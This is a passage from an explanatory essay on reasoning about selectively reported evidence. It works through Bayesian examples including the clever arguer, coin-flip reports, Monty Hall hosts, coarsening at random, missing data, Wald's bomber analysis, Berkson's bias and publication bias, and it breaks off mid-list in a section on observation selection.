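# Filtered evidence: reasoning about how the evidence was selected

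## Background: a fact and the report of a fact

Filtered evidence is true evidence that reached someone because some process selected it, often for the conclusion it supports. Examples include the evidence in a lawyer's brief, an advertisement, or a shelf of memoirs by people who got rich. The usual advice to check whether evidence is true does not help much here, because every item can be true. What the evidence supports depends on the selection rule, which is the process that determines which facts reach the person for each way the world might be. The sender is the party who selects or produces the evidence, and the receiver is the party who draws a conclusion from it.

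A much-used example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line*, in which two sealed boxes are up for auction and one holds a diamond. A "clever arguer" sells his services to whichever owner bids more. He first writes at the foot of a page that his client's box contains the diamond, then fills the space above with evidence for that conclusion. He writes that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds carry more often than empty boxes do, and that it is lighter than the other box. He leaves out every sign that points the other way. The sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), adds that the law forbids the seller to say anything false and that the buyer cannot inspect the box herself.

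She has to decide how far his speech should change her mind. Each sentence is true and, taken alone, favours the diamond. If she treats each one like any other true fact, a seller with enough signs to choose from can convince her of anything, but if she ignores him, she loses real information about the box. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider just one box from here on, which either holds a diamond or is empty.

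### Bayes' rule, and what to put into it

The buyer's probability that the box holds a diamond, before she hears anything, is her prior. Her probability afterwards is her posterior. Dividing the probability that a hypothesis is true by the probability that it is false gives the odds, so a probability of 1/2 is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 8/9 is odds of 8 to 1. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

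posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence affects the comparison between hypotheses only through this ratio. Suppose that 60 per cent of diamond boxes have a blue stamp and 30 per cent of empty ones do. A buyer starts at even odds that a box holds a diamond, then walks up to it and sees a blue stamp. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3.

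That buyer looked for herself. A buyer who hears about the stamp from the seller is in a different position because of a second requirement, that the evidence she puts into the rule must be all the evidence she has. Philosophers call this the principle of total evidence, and Schurz, a philosopher of science, lists Rudolf Carnap (1950) among those who introduced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* includes the same requirement in the updating rule itself, which applies to a piece of evidence only when it is all the evidence the person has just received.

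The buyer learns that the box has a blue stamp, and also that this particular seller, who gains if she buys and could have mentioned other things, mentioned the stamp. The seller's mention of the stamp is the report, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from the fact: "The spoken sentence is not the fact itself". Since the seller cannot lie, the report guarantees the fact, but the box could have a blue stamp without the seller mentioning it. The likelihood ratio should therefore use the probability of the report under each hypothesis, not the probability of the stamp.

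A fact and the report of that fact can even change a probability in opposite directions. Suppose some boxes also come with an appraiser's certificate, which is better evidence than the stamp. Whether or not a box is stamped, the certificate comes with 90 per cent of diamond boxes and 10 per cent of empty ones. The seller mentions the certificate if he has one, and otherwise mentions the stamp if there is one. The chance that he mentions the stamp is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, if the box holds a diamond and 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, if it is empty. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore 2/9, and the buyer's probability of a diamond should fall from 0.50 to 0.18, even though the report is true and the stamp itself is evidence for a diamond.

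This is a little different from doubting a witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) describes a man who tells you that his name is Fritz and whom you later discover to be a pathological liar. After the discovery, his word no longer supports the claim that his name is Fritz, though you have not learned that he has some other name. Epistemologists call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. Learning that a report was selected does not weaken its support for the fact it reports. The buyer can be certain of the stamp and still have to rethink what she can infer from hearing about it.

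Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern describe this mistake in *Updating Probabilities* (2003) by distinguishing two spaces. The "naive space" lists the ways the world might be, such as diamond or no diamond. The "sophisticated space" also lists what the speaker would have said in each of them. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show host chooses a door to open, and people who get the puzzle wrong are typically working in the naive space. Grünwald and Halpern warn that the sophisticated space is often hard to write down, because it must include everything the speaker could have said and the conditions under which he would have said it.

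### Ten flips of a coin

A second example in Yudkowsky's essay is simple enough to calculate completely. A coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times out of the receiver's sight, then truthfully tells her that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker came to mention those flips. Of the cases listed below, Zack M. Davis works out the two furthest apart in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), and another falls between them.

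Suppose the speaker chose the 4th, 6th and 9th flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed. Then the receiver can treat them as if she had watched them herself. Each head is twice as likely from the heads-favouring coin, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and her posterior for that coin is 8/9, about 0.89.

Suppose instead that he always lists every head and never mentions a tail. She can then infer the results of all ten flips from the same sentence, because the seven he left out must have been tails. Three heads multiply the odds by 8 and seven tails divide them by 128, so the likelihood ratio is 1/16 and the posterior is 1/17, about 0.06.

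The remaining speaker is closer to a salesman. If the ten flips contain at least three heads, he picks three of them at random and names those. If they contain fewer, he says nothing. He is equally likely to name any of the 120 possible sets of three positions whichever way the coin leans, so the positions themselves are uninformative. The receiver learns only that there were at least three heads. The heads-favouring coin gives at least three heads in ten flips with probability 0.997, and the tails-favouring coin does so with probability 0.701. The ratio is about 1.42 and the posterior is 0.59. These three heads are as real as the ones in the first case, but a coin weighted the other way would also have supplied three heads about seven times in ten.

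"Almost anything" does have limits here. If the speaker's choice of what to say depends only on how the flips fell, plus perhaps some randomness, then his sentence is compatible only with sequences that have heads in those three places. The least favourable of these has tails everywhere else, for a ratio of 1/16, and the most favourable is ten heads in a row, for a ratio of 1,024. The same true sentence can therefore leave the receiver's probability anywhere from 0.06 to 0.999, and a speaker who lists all the heads puts it at the bottom of that range.

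For Davis, the lesson is that the receiver needs to know the selection rule, because then she can correct for it perfectly. If she mistakes the man who lists heads for the man who fixed his positions in advance, she will assign a probability of 0.89 when she should assign 0.06, even though nobody has lied to her.

### Conservation of expected evidence

There is a general limit on what a seller can do to a buyer who reasons correctly. Yudkowsky named it in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: take all the posteriors a person might end up with, weight each by how probable she thinks it is that she will end up there, and the average equals her prior. For a report R that she may or may not hear, and a hypothesis H,

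P(H) = P(H | R) × P(R) + P(H | no R) × P(no R)

Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that this follows directly from the law of total probability, and that it holds for any number of outcomes and however far ahead one looks. The idea is much older than its name, since probabilists have long described a sequence of updated probabilities as a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game.

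The speaker who names three random heads when he can provides a good check. Before he speaks, the receiver thinks it 0.849 probable that he will name three heads, which would raise her probability that the coin favours heads to 0.587. She thinks it 0.151 probable that he will stay silent, which would lower it to 0.011, since the heads-favouring coin hardly ever gives fewer than three heads. The weighted average is 0.849 × 0.587 + 0.151 × 0.011 = 0.500, which equals her prior.

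She can predict the direction in which her confidence will move without violating conservation of expected evidence. She is 85 per cent sure that she is about to become more confident in heads, but this likely rise is small, and the unlikely fall that balances it is large. The rise comes from hearing the report "three heads" and the fall from not hearing it, since this speaker never reports tails. Abram Demski covers both points, which are easy to get wrong, in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019).

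The seller cannot have a way of talking that raises the buyer's probability of a diamond whatever is in the box. Every posterior she could reach would then lie above her prior, but their average must equal it. If some of the things he might say raise her probability, then others, or his silence, must lower it. A pitch that he would deliver word for word over a full box and an empty one has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and a buyer who knows this does not change her probability on hearing it. Yudkowsky's historical illustration is Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 published an attack on the way courts convicted them. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, on the grounds that witches like to appear virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison against the accused. Spee had seen every branch of this reasoning,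 whereas someone who heard about a single case met only one and might have found it persuasive.

The protection holds only on average, and it depends on how well the receiver understands the selection rule. An honest draw from a tails-favouring coin can still raise her credence to 0.59, and under the salesman's rule it does so seven times in ten.

Conservation also determines how the buyer's confidence should change while the seller is talking. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader proposed that she should lower her probability as soon as she learns that a hired arguer is about to begin, to compensate for the bias to come. Yudkowsky disagreed. He argued that her probability should start at 0.5 and rise with each point the arguer makes, because each point rules out his having had fewer. It should drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because that rules out his having more. We can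 calculate these changes in the coin example by having the speaker name heads one at a time, in random order, and stop when he runs out.

| Heads named so far | Probability the coin favours heads, if he may have more to name | Probability if he has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The row for three heads contains two of the earlier answers, 0.59 and 0.06, which differ only in whether the list is complete. Five heads raise the receiver's probability to 0.81 while the speaker may still add more, but once the speaker has finished they favor neither side, because five heads in ten is an even balance. Another commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer before he could make his first point. The buyer should then stay at about one half, because the arguer did not choose to be silent, so she learns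 nothing from his silence about what he had left to say.

### What the sender is able to do

Working out a selection rule usually starts with what the sender can do. He may be able to forge evidence, withhold it, pick the best from a large stock, or design the investigation that produces it.

A seller who can forge may report a blue stamp on a box that has none. His report no longer guarantees the fact, so the buyer has to consider how often he would report a blue stamp when there isn't one. Forged evidence falls outside the definition of filtered evidence. The theory of selection mostly excludes it by assuming either that some penalty deters lying or that the receiver can verify whatever she is shown.

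A seller who can only withhold evidence has less power than one who can fabricate it. He cannot invent a certificate, but he can hide an unflattering one. If the buyer knows that sellers generally get their boxes appraised, she can reason about a missing certificate, just as she could reason about the seven flips that the person listing only heads left out.

A sender's report is harder to interpret when he has many facts and room to show only a few. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. Ten thousand flips will yield about a hundred tails, and a speaker who reports only those can convince a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails. He too is withholding evidence, in fact most of his results, but nobody expects to hear all ten thousand, so the gaps are less noticeable than the missing certificate. His listener needs to know how many results he had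 and how he chose which ones to report.

The designer acts before there is any evidence to hide. He chooses which appraiser will examine the box and how strict the test will be, tells the buyer exactly what he has arranged, and shows her the result whatever it is. Conservation of expected evidence still applies, so her posterior, averaged over the possible results, equals her prior. But he can choose how the posteriors spread around that average. If she will buy whenever a diamond is more likely than not, he will prefer a test that often leaves her posterior just above one half to one that reveals for certain what is in the box.

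## When the selection rule can be ignored

A buyer who walks up to the box and sees the blue stamp has no selection rule to work out. Some reports are just as easy to use, such as the one from the speaker who picked three coin flips in advance and then read out how they landed. Statisticians have found the exact condition under which a receiver can ignore the sender's selection rule and update on the reported fact alone. The Monty Hall puzzle is the simplest illustration of this condition.

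### Three hosts

In Yudkowsky's version, one of three rooms contains $100,000 and the other two are empty. The contestant thinks the three rooms are equally likely to hold the money and picks door 1. The host opens door 2, revealing an empty room, and asks whether she would like to switch to door 3. If she updates only on the fact that room 2 is empty, doors 1 and 3 each have probability 1/2 and she has no reason to switch.

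Yudkowsky compares three hosts, and the right answer is different for each. In the table, a host with two empty doors to choose from picks one at random.

| The host's rule | Probability that he shows room 2 empty, if the money is behind door 1 | The same, if the money is behind door 3 | Probability of door 1 once he has done so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens an empty door that she did not pick | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
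| Always opens door 2, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens an empty door only if she has picked the money | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Knowing that door 2 is empty is enough to get the right answer only if the host always opens door 2. That host might have revealed the money, and he was equally likely to show an empty room whether the money was behind door 1 or door 3. A host who must show an empty room had to open door 2 if the money was behind door 3, but if it was behind door 1, he was equally likely to open either door 2 or door 3. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 2 when the money is behind door 3 as when it is behind door 1, so she should switch. If the host opens a door only when she has already picked the one with the money, switching is certain to lose.

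### A host with a favourite door

The answer of 1/3 assumed that the host is impartial when both of the other rooms are empty. Suppose instead that he then opens the higher-numbered door with probability q. The contestant has picked door 1 and he opens door 3. He does this with probability q if the money is behind door 1, with certainty if it is behind door 2, and never if it is behind door 3. Since the doors started level, Bayes' rule reduces to a ratio that Cut the Knot's *Monty Hall Problem Redux* also uses:

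P(money behind door 1 | he opens door 3) = q / (q + 1 + 0) = q/(1 + q)

An impartial host has q = 1/2, which gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 again. If q = 1, the probability is 1/2, the same as if we ignored how he chose which door to open. If q = 0, he opens door 3 only when he has to, so the money must be behind door 2. When he opens door 2 instead, 1 − q replaces q in the calculation, and door 1 has probability (1 − q)/(2 − q). The average of the two answers, weighted by how often he opens each door, is 1/3, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

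However strong the host's preference, q/(1 + q) is never more than 1/2, so switching never lowers the contestant's chance of winning. *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010) distinguishes her overall chance of winning from her chance given which door the host opened. If she always switches, her overall chance is 2/3 whatever q is, because she wins whenever her first pick was wrong. To find her chance given the opened door, she needs an assumption about how the host chooses when he could open either door.

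### Coarsening at random

The hosts differ in one respect that generalises. A receiver who updates on a bare fact deletes the states in which it is false and keeps the others in their old proportions. A receiver who updates on the report also multiplies the probability of each remaining state by the chance that the sender would have made this report there. If that chance is the same in all of them, it cancels, and the two methods agree. Writing U for the reported fact, the condition is

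P(report of U | w) = P(report of U | w′) for any two possible states w and w′ in which U is true.

Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. The selection rule can be ignored even if the sender mentions a fact only one time in a hundred, as long as that rate is the same in every state where the fact is true. The rule matters when the chance of a mention depends on something else about the state, as it did for the seller who mentioned the stamp only when he had no certificate.

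We can measure the damage for a single hypothesis H by splitting the likelihood ratio in two:

likelihood ratio of the report = likelihood ratio of the fact × P(report | fact, H) / P(report | fact, not H)

For that seller, the second factor is 0.1/0.9, the ratio of the chances that he has no certificate. Multiplying the stamp's ratio of 2 by this factor gives 2/9. Coarsening at random guarantees that the second factor is 1 for every hypothesis about the state, but a receiver who cares about only one hypothesis needs it to be 1 only for that one.

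Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, introduced the condition for data that locate a value only within some range or set, such as a rounded weight, an age given to the nearest five years, or a survival time known only to exceed the length of the study. For estimating an unknown quantity from many such data, they also required that the parameters of the data and of the coarsening process be distinct. For example, an inspector might weigh bags of sugar from one of two factories without knowing which. Each factory's scale sometimes fails, regardless of the bag's weight, so the first condition holds. But if the factory whose scale fails more often also fills its bags fuller, a run of failures is evidence about the average weight, and the inspector should not ignore it.

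### How often the condition holds

The condition always holds if no two of the possible reports can be true together, because the sender then has only one true report available in each state. This happens, for example, when the sender cannot lie and must answer a yes-or-no question chosen by the receiver. *Updating Probabilities* includes a proof that no other arrangement of reports guarantees the condition for all probabilities.

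The condition usually fails when reports overlap. The host who must show an empty room has two possible reports, "room 2 is empty" and "room 3 is empty", and both are true if the money is behind door 1. He is certain to open door 2 if the money is behind door 3, so coarsening at random requires him to be certain to open door 2 when the money is behind door 1 as well. By the same argument, he must also be certain to open door 3 when the money is behind door 1. He cannot do both, so whatever his q, a contestant who updates only on the fact that the room is empty will get the wrong probabilities for at least one of the doors the host might open. Grünwald and Halpern show more generally that if a sender has only two reports and sometimes makes each, and the two facts can be true together but need not be, the condition cannot hold for both reports.

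*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) describes someone who rolls a die out of sight and says either that the result is among 1, 2, 3 and 4 or that it is among 3, 4, 5 and 6, tossing a coin to choose when both are true. A listener who hears the first statement and updates only on the fact that the result is among 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives each number a probability of 1/4. But a 1 or a 2 would always have led to this statement, while a 3 or a 4 would have led to it only half the time, so the right probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

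With three possible reports, the condition can hold in slightly more cases. If exactly two of the three facts are true in every state, and every pair is possible, Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds if and only if the sender reports each true fact with probability 1/2. A host who may open any empty door, including the one the contestant picked, would meet this requirement by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two empty doors, but not by favouring one of them.

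A more robust way to meet the condition is to choose the question independently of the answer. Suppose the host has forgotten where the money is and tosses a coin to decide between doors 2 and 3. He may reveal the money by accident. But if he opens door 2 and the room is empty, the chance of that was 1/2 whether the money was behind door 1 or door 3, so the contestant can update on room 2 being empty without considering how the host chose the door. Grünwald and Halpern describe this as picking a sensor at random and reporting whatever it reads. They prove that this procedure can produce every case of coarsening at random, and no other cases, if the experimenter may also discard some readings and draw again, as long as the overall chance of discarding is the same in every state.

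A receiver cannot test whether coarsening at random holds by collecting more reports. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, when there are finitely many possible states and reports, any frequencies of reports are compatible with the condition. For example, a viewer might watch hundreds of shows in which the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2 half the time and door 3 the other half, without ever learning where the money was. What she sees is consistent with coarsening at random if the money is never behind door 1. She cannot rule that out from the host's choices alone, so she has to know something about where the producers put the money.

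### Missing data

Fifteen years before the article with Heitjan, Rubin had worked on the special case of a table with missing entries, where each report is either an exact value or nothing. *Inference and missing data* (Rubin, 1976) set out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the missing entries. Statisticians now sort such processes into three classes. A drug trial in which some patients never come back for the final blood-pressure reading can illustrate all three.

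Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any of the data. For example, if a clerk loses a box of files that were packed in no particular order, the analyst's sample is smaller but still unbiased.

Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst has on record. For example, a drug might work for 80 per cent of 50 younger patients and 40 per cent of 50 older ones, which is 60 per cent overall. All the younger patients return but only half of the older ones do, and within each age group, returning is unrelated to whether the drug worked. The analyst sees 50 successes in 75 patients, or 67 per cent, so the patients who return are not a representative sample, despite the name "missing at random". But she has everyone's age, so she can recover the 60 per cent by weighting each age group's success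 rate by the group's original size.

Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything on record. Suppose that the drug helps 60 patients out of 100, and that all 60 return but only 15 of the other 40 do, because people give up on a drug that isn't working. The analyst sees 60 successes in 75, or 80 per cent. She could have the same records from a trial in which the drug helped 80 patients and a clerk lost 25 files at random, so no calculation on those records can distinguish the two. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study in which physicians judged that the drug affected the dropouts very differently from the patients who stayed.

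Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complain that statisticians use "missing at random" inconsistently. One source of confusion is whether the condition has to hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred or only for the one that did. *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) covers both Rubin's original definition and a variant called "always missing at random". The condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another, as it does with the host who opens door 3 whenever he can. A contestant can use the bare fact of what the door revealed if he opens door 3, but not if he opens door 2. Someone updating on the one report she has received needs the condition to hold only for that report.

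### Shafer's protocols

The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that probability theory does not justify updating on a fact unless the person already had a protocol, a set of rules that fixes what she may learn at each stage. Shafer (2021), in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, restates the argument by picturing a protocol as a branching tree. Someone watching three coin flips in order could see 8 possible sequences, which give 256 possible events if we count every set of sequences as an event. But she can only be at one of 15 points in the tree: the start, 2 points after the first flip, 4 after the second and 8 after the third. "At least one flip came up heads" is one of the 256 events but matches none of the 15 points, so she will never have learned only that. The textbook formula P(A and B)/P(B) still gives a number when B is this event, but Shafer objects to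 treating that number as the probability she should adopt when somebody tells her B.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer traces the problem to Thomas Bayes's essay. If B happens before A is settled, Abraham de Moivre's earlier arguments are enough to fix the probability of A after B. But often A is already settled when a person learns B, as when the money is already behind a door. Shafer holds that Bayes then needed to judge also that her learning B was independent of the uncertainties about A. Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, likewise allows the usual revision only in exceptional circumstances.

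A person who skips this judgement can lose money. In the game where the host must show an empty room, the contestant at first values a ticket that pays $1 if the money is behind door 1 at about 33 cents. If she updates only on the fact that the room is empty, she will value the ticket at 50 cents after the host opens a door, whichever door he opens. A bookmaker who knows this can buy the ticket from her for 33 cents before the door opens and sell it back for 50 cents afterwards, so she loses 17 cents wherever the money is. Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) warns that conditioning on whatever comes along may even invite "manipulation by those supplying the information".

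Bayesians commonly reply that she should use her total evidence, which here includes the fact that she learned B. If she does not know the host's rule, she can assign probabilities to the possible rules. This is easy when the host has a favourite door. If his preference is independent of where the money is, only her average estimate of q enters the formula, and if she has no idea which door he prefers, that average is 1/2 and the answer is 1/3.

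Shafer answers that this reply already assumes a protocol, since she has now said what she might have learned in every state. He objects to leaving the assumption implicit because people who try to write the protocol down often find that they can't. In his example, a prisoner named Art persuades a guard to name one of the two other prisoners as someone who will go free. This is the Monty Hall problem again, and Shafer thinks Art has no good Bayesian argument if he has no evidence about how the guard would choose between two true answers. Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), the article Shafer was commenting on in 2021, treats such puzzles with imprecise probabilities, which allow an event's probability to be a range instead of a single number. If the contestant leaves q open, she can say only that the probability of door 1 lies between 0 and 1/2, which is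 still enough for her to switch.

The Bayesian reply therefore seems good enough for the Monty Hall problem, because one number can represent everything unknown about the host. Shafer's objection is stronger in the salesman's case, because the buyer would struggle even to list what the salesman might have said.

By 1992 Shafer had softened his requirement. He allowed that a person without a protocol can still argue persuasively from the bare fact, provided that nothing systematically biased the choice of what she learned. The guard fails this test, because Art remains among those who may die whichever name the guard gives. Shafer wanted to define "no systematic bias" more exactly, but he could see no way to do so except by specifying a random mechanism, such as one that draws a way of dividing up the possibilities and reports which part contains the truth. This mechanism is Grünwald and Halpern's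 randomly chosen sensor, and Shafer conceded that it is itself a protocol.

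## Selection effects that nobody intended

Many filters operate without anyone choosing what to leave out. Small fish slip through a net, damaged planes crash, and healthy people stay out of hospital. The remaining evidence can be as lopsided as a salesman's pitch, but it is easier to correct in one respect, because a net keeps the same mesh after people learn to allow for it, while a salesman may change his pitch.

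One formula covers all these cases. Let f(x) be the true density of x, meaning how common each value really is, and let s(x) be the chance that a case with value x gets into the record. Then

density of x in the record = f(x) × s(x) / S

where S is the average of s(x) over all cases, or the overall chance that a case gets in. Dividing by S makes the frequencies add up to 1 again. If s(x) is the same for every x, it cancels and the record is representative. Otherwise, someone who knows s(x) can recover the true density by dividing the recorded one by s(x) and rescaling. A constant factor in s(x) makes no difference, so she needs only the relative chances, but she can recover nothing about values for which s(x) is zero.

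### Nets, bombers and hospitals

The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined an ichthyologist who casts a net into the sea and studies the catch. He concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills (quoted in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*). If the mesh lets through anything shorter than two inches, the catch would support the first conclusion whether or not the sea contained smaller creatures.

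Statisticians call this truncation, meaning that s(x) is zero on one side of a cutoff. If the net holds everything longer than two inches, the proportions among creatures above that length are correct in the catch. For example, if five-inch fish outnumber ten-inch fish by three to one in the catch, they do in the sea too. But the catch contains no information about how many smaller creatures there are, unless the ichthyologist assumes a shape for the whole distribution. His claim about gills is better supported, though he has evidence for it only among creatures longer than two inches.

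In survivorship bias, the chance of survival filters the evidence, as the mesh does in a net. In the popular version of the best-known example, American bombers return from Germany during the Second World War with most of their bullet holes in the fuselage, so the military plans to put armour there. The statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit in the engines are the ones that did not come back.

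Wald left eight technical memoranda from around 1943, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). In one of them, he works through a hypothetical mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return, 240 undamaged and the others with a total of 202 holes.

Wald first estimates q, the chance that a plane survives a single hit, on the assumption that earlier hits do not weaken it. If 68 planes return with exactly one hit, then 68/q planes must have taken exactly one. Another 29 return with two hits, 12 with three and 10 with four. If every lost plane was hit, and none took more than four hits, these groups must add up to the 160 planes that did not return unscathed:

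68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85. To get the figure for each part of the plane, Wald multiplies 0.85 by that part's share of the holes and divides by its share of the plane's area, which he assumes equals its share of all hits.

| Part | Share of area | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance that one hit brings the plane down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
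| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 2% |

Wald solves the general formula for a different unknown, the filter s(x). He has the true distribution of hits and the distribution among survivors, and he wants s(x) because the hits that keep a plane out of the sample are the ones that kill its crew.

Wald also shows that the holes alone are not enough to identify the vulnerable areas. Suppose all the holes on returning planes are in one of two areas. Hits on the other area may always be fatal, or the enemy may never hit it. The surviving planes would look the same in either case. So Wald needed the distribution of hits from another source, such as the known scatter of the guns or a trial with dummy bullets, a step that the popular story leaves out.

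In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found "very little evidence for the best bits" of the story. He writes that Wald said nothing about what the military should do, but this is slightly too strong, since Wald says in the last memorandum that such results can serve as "guides for locating protective armor". The claim that the military planned to protect the parts with the most holes comes from a later recollection by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis. Casselman regards anything beyond the memoranda and Wallis's recollections as plausible reconstruction at best.

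Selection can also create a correlation between two unrelated things. Berkson (1946) raised this problem for studies of hospital patients in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, and it is now named after him. Suppose diabetes and gallstones each affect one in ten people in a town of 10,000, independently of each other. The hospital admits half of the people who have at least one of the conditions and a tenth of those who have neither.

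| | In the town | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 100 | 50 |
| Diabetes only | 900 | 450 |
| Gallstones only | 900 | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 810 |

In the town, 10 per cent of diabetics have gallstones, and so do 10 per cent of everyone else. In the hospital, the figure is still 10 per cent for diabetics but 36 per cent for other patients (450 out of 1,260). A doctor who sees only hospital patients might conclude that diabetes protects against gallstones. The rate is higher among the other patients because they needed a reason besides diabetes to be in hospital, and gallstones are a common one.

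Admission to hospital is a common effect of the two conditions, and selecting on a common effect usually distorts the relationship between its causes. The size of the distortion follows from the formula. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly the two conditions go together and is 1 when they are unrelated, changes by a factor of

s(both) × s(neither) / (s(diabetes only) × s(gallstones only))

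or 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2 in this hospital. The factor can also be above 1. If having both conditions made admission far more likely than having either one, the doctor could see a positive association that does not exist in the town.

### Published results

Scientific journals are a filter with many people behind it, most of whom have no particular conclusion in mind. Editors prefer clear results, and researchers don't bother to write up the others. Suppose that a treatment has a true effect of 0.2 and that studies of it have a standard error of 0.2, so their estimates form a normal curve around the truth with that standard deviation. Journals publish only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, a common threshold for statistical significance. Here the bar is at 0.392, which is 0.96 standard errors above the true effect, and about 17 per cent of studies clear it. With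 φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area to the left of a point, the average published estimate is

0.2 + 0.2 × φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)) = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.252/0.169 ≈ 0.50

The literature therefore overstates the effect by a factor of 2.5, even though every researcher reported her result honestly. A study that estimated the effect correctly, at 0.2, could not appear because its result would fall below the threshold for publication. More studies would not help, because the average of the published ones would converge on 0.50.

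How much a single published estimate of 0.50 should change a reader's mind depends on what else she could have seen. If she is comparing an effect of 0.2 with no effect and treats the estimate as an ordinary observation, it is 7.4 times as probable if the effect is 0.2. But suppose that so many laboratories were studying the treatment that some significant result was bound to appear, and she comes across one of the significant results at random. She should then divide each probability by the chance that a study's result is significant, which is 16.9 per cent if the effect is 0.2 and 2.5 per cent if there is none. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, so the estimate barely favours an effect of 0.2 over no effect.

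A second reader was waiting for one particular study and would have noticed if it had never come out. For him the ratio of 7.4 is still correct, because an estimate of 0.50 gets published whatever the true effect is, so the selection rule cancels out of the ratio. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) draws the corresponding distinction between truncated data, where readers see only the published studies, and censored data, where they also know that the unpublished ones exist, for example from preregistrations.

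Real journals do not announce their s(x), so Andrews and Kasy estimate it, in two ways. Their first method needs systematic replications, in which someone repeats each published study with the same protocol on a new sample and reports the result whatever it is. Without selection, the original and the replication would be interchangeable. A significant original followed by an insignificant replication would be just as common as the reverse. If journals are ten times as likely to publish significant results, the first pattern will be ten times as common. In general, for any two results a and b,

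frequency of (original b, replication a) / frequency of (original a, replication b) = s(b)/s(a)

The second method needs only the published studies, as long as their standard errors vary. Without selection, the estimates from imprecise studies should look like a noisier version of those from precise ones. If small studies with estimates near zero are missing, the size of the gap shows how strongly journals select. Unlike the replication method, this one assumes that a study's precision is unrelated to the true effect it measures. That assumption could fail if researchers plan larger samples when they expect smaller effects.

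Once they have the relative chances of publication, Andrews and Kasy can correct individual studies. For each possible true effect, the formula gives the distribution of published estimates. They choose the true effect for which the published estimate would be the median, so that the corrected figure is equally likely to be too high or too low. In the example above, a published estimate of 0.475 corrects to 0.20, and 0.50 corrects to about 0.31. An estimate of 0.60 needs little correction because it is well above the threshold, and it becomes 0.54. They correct confidence intervals similarly, and widen them when they also had to estimate the chances of publication.

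They estimate from replication projects in experimental economics and psychology that results significant at the 5 per cent level were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. The second method, applied to the original studies alone, gives similar answers, which lends some support to its extra assumption. In research on the minimum wage, studies that found a significant negative effect on employment were about 3 times more likely to be published than those that found no significant effect. For the effect of mass deworming on children's weight, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out the absence of selection.

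The basic method assumes that the chance of publication depends only on the result. It can handle a researcher who runs many independent analyses and submits the significant ones, though that choice is deliberate and so belongs with the theory of interested senders. Other ways of manipulating a result require a more general model, in which the chance of publication also depends on the true effect.

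### When the observer might not have survived

Some filters remove the observer along with the evidence. In a case the philosopher John Leslie introduced in 1989, a prisoner stands before a firing squad, hears the shots and finds that he is still alive. Either the shooters meant to miss, or they fired at random in his general direction. His survival seems to be strong evidence that they meant to miss, but philosophers disagree about whether it is, because he could never have observed his own death.

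The case for cancelling borrows from Eddington's net. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, describes an angler who wonders whether a pond holds mostly large fish or mostly small ones. Her net is certain to catch one fish per throw, and it brings up a large one. She then notices that the holes are too big to hold a small fish. With that net she would have caught a large fish from either pond, so the catch is no evidence at all. Applied to the prisoner, the reasoning runs:

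1. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first.
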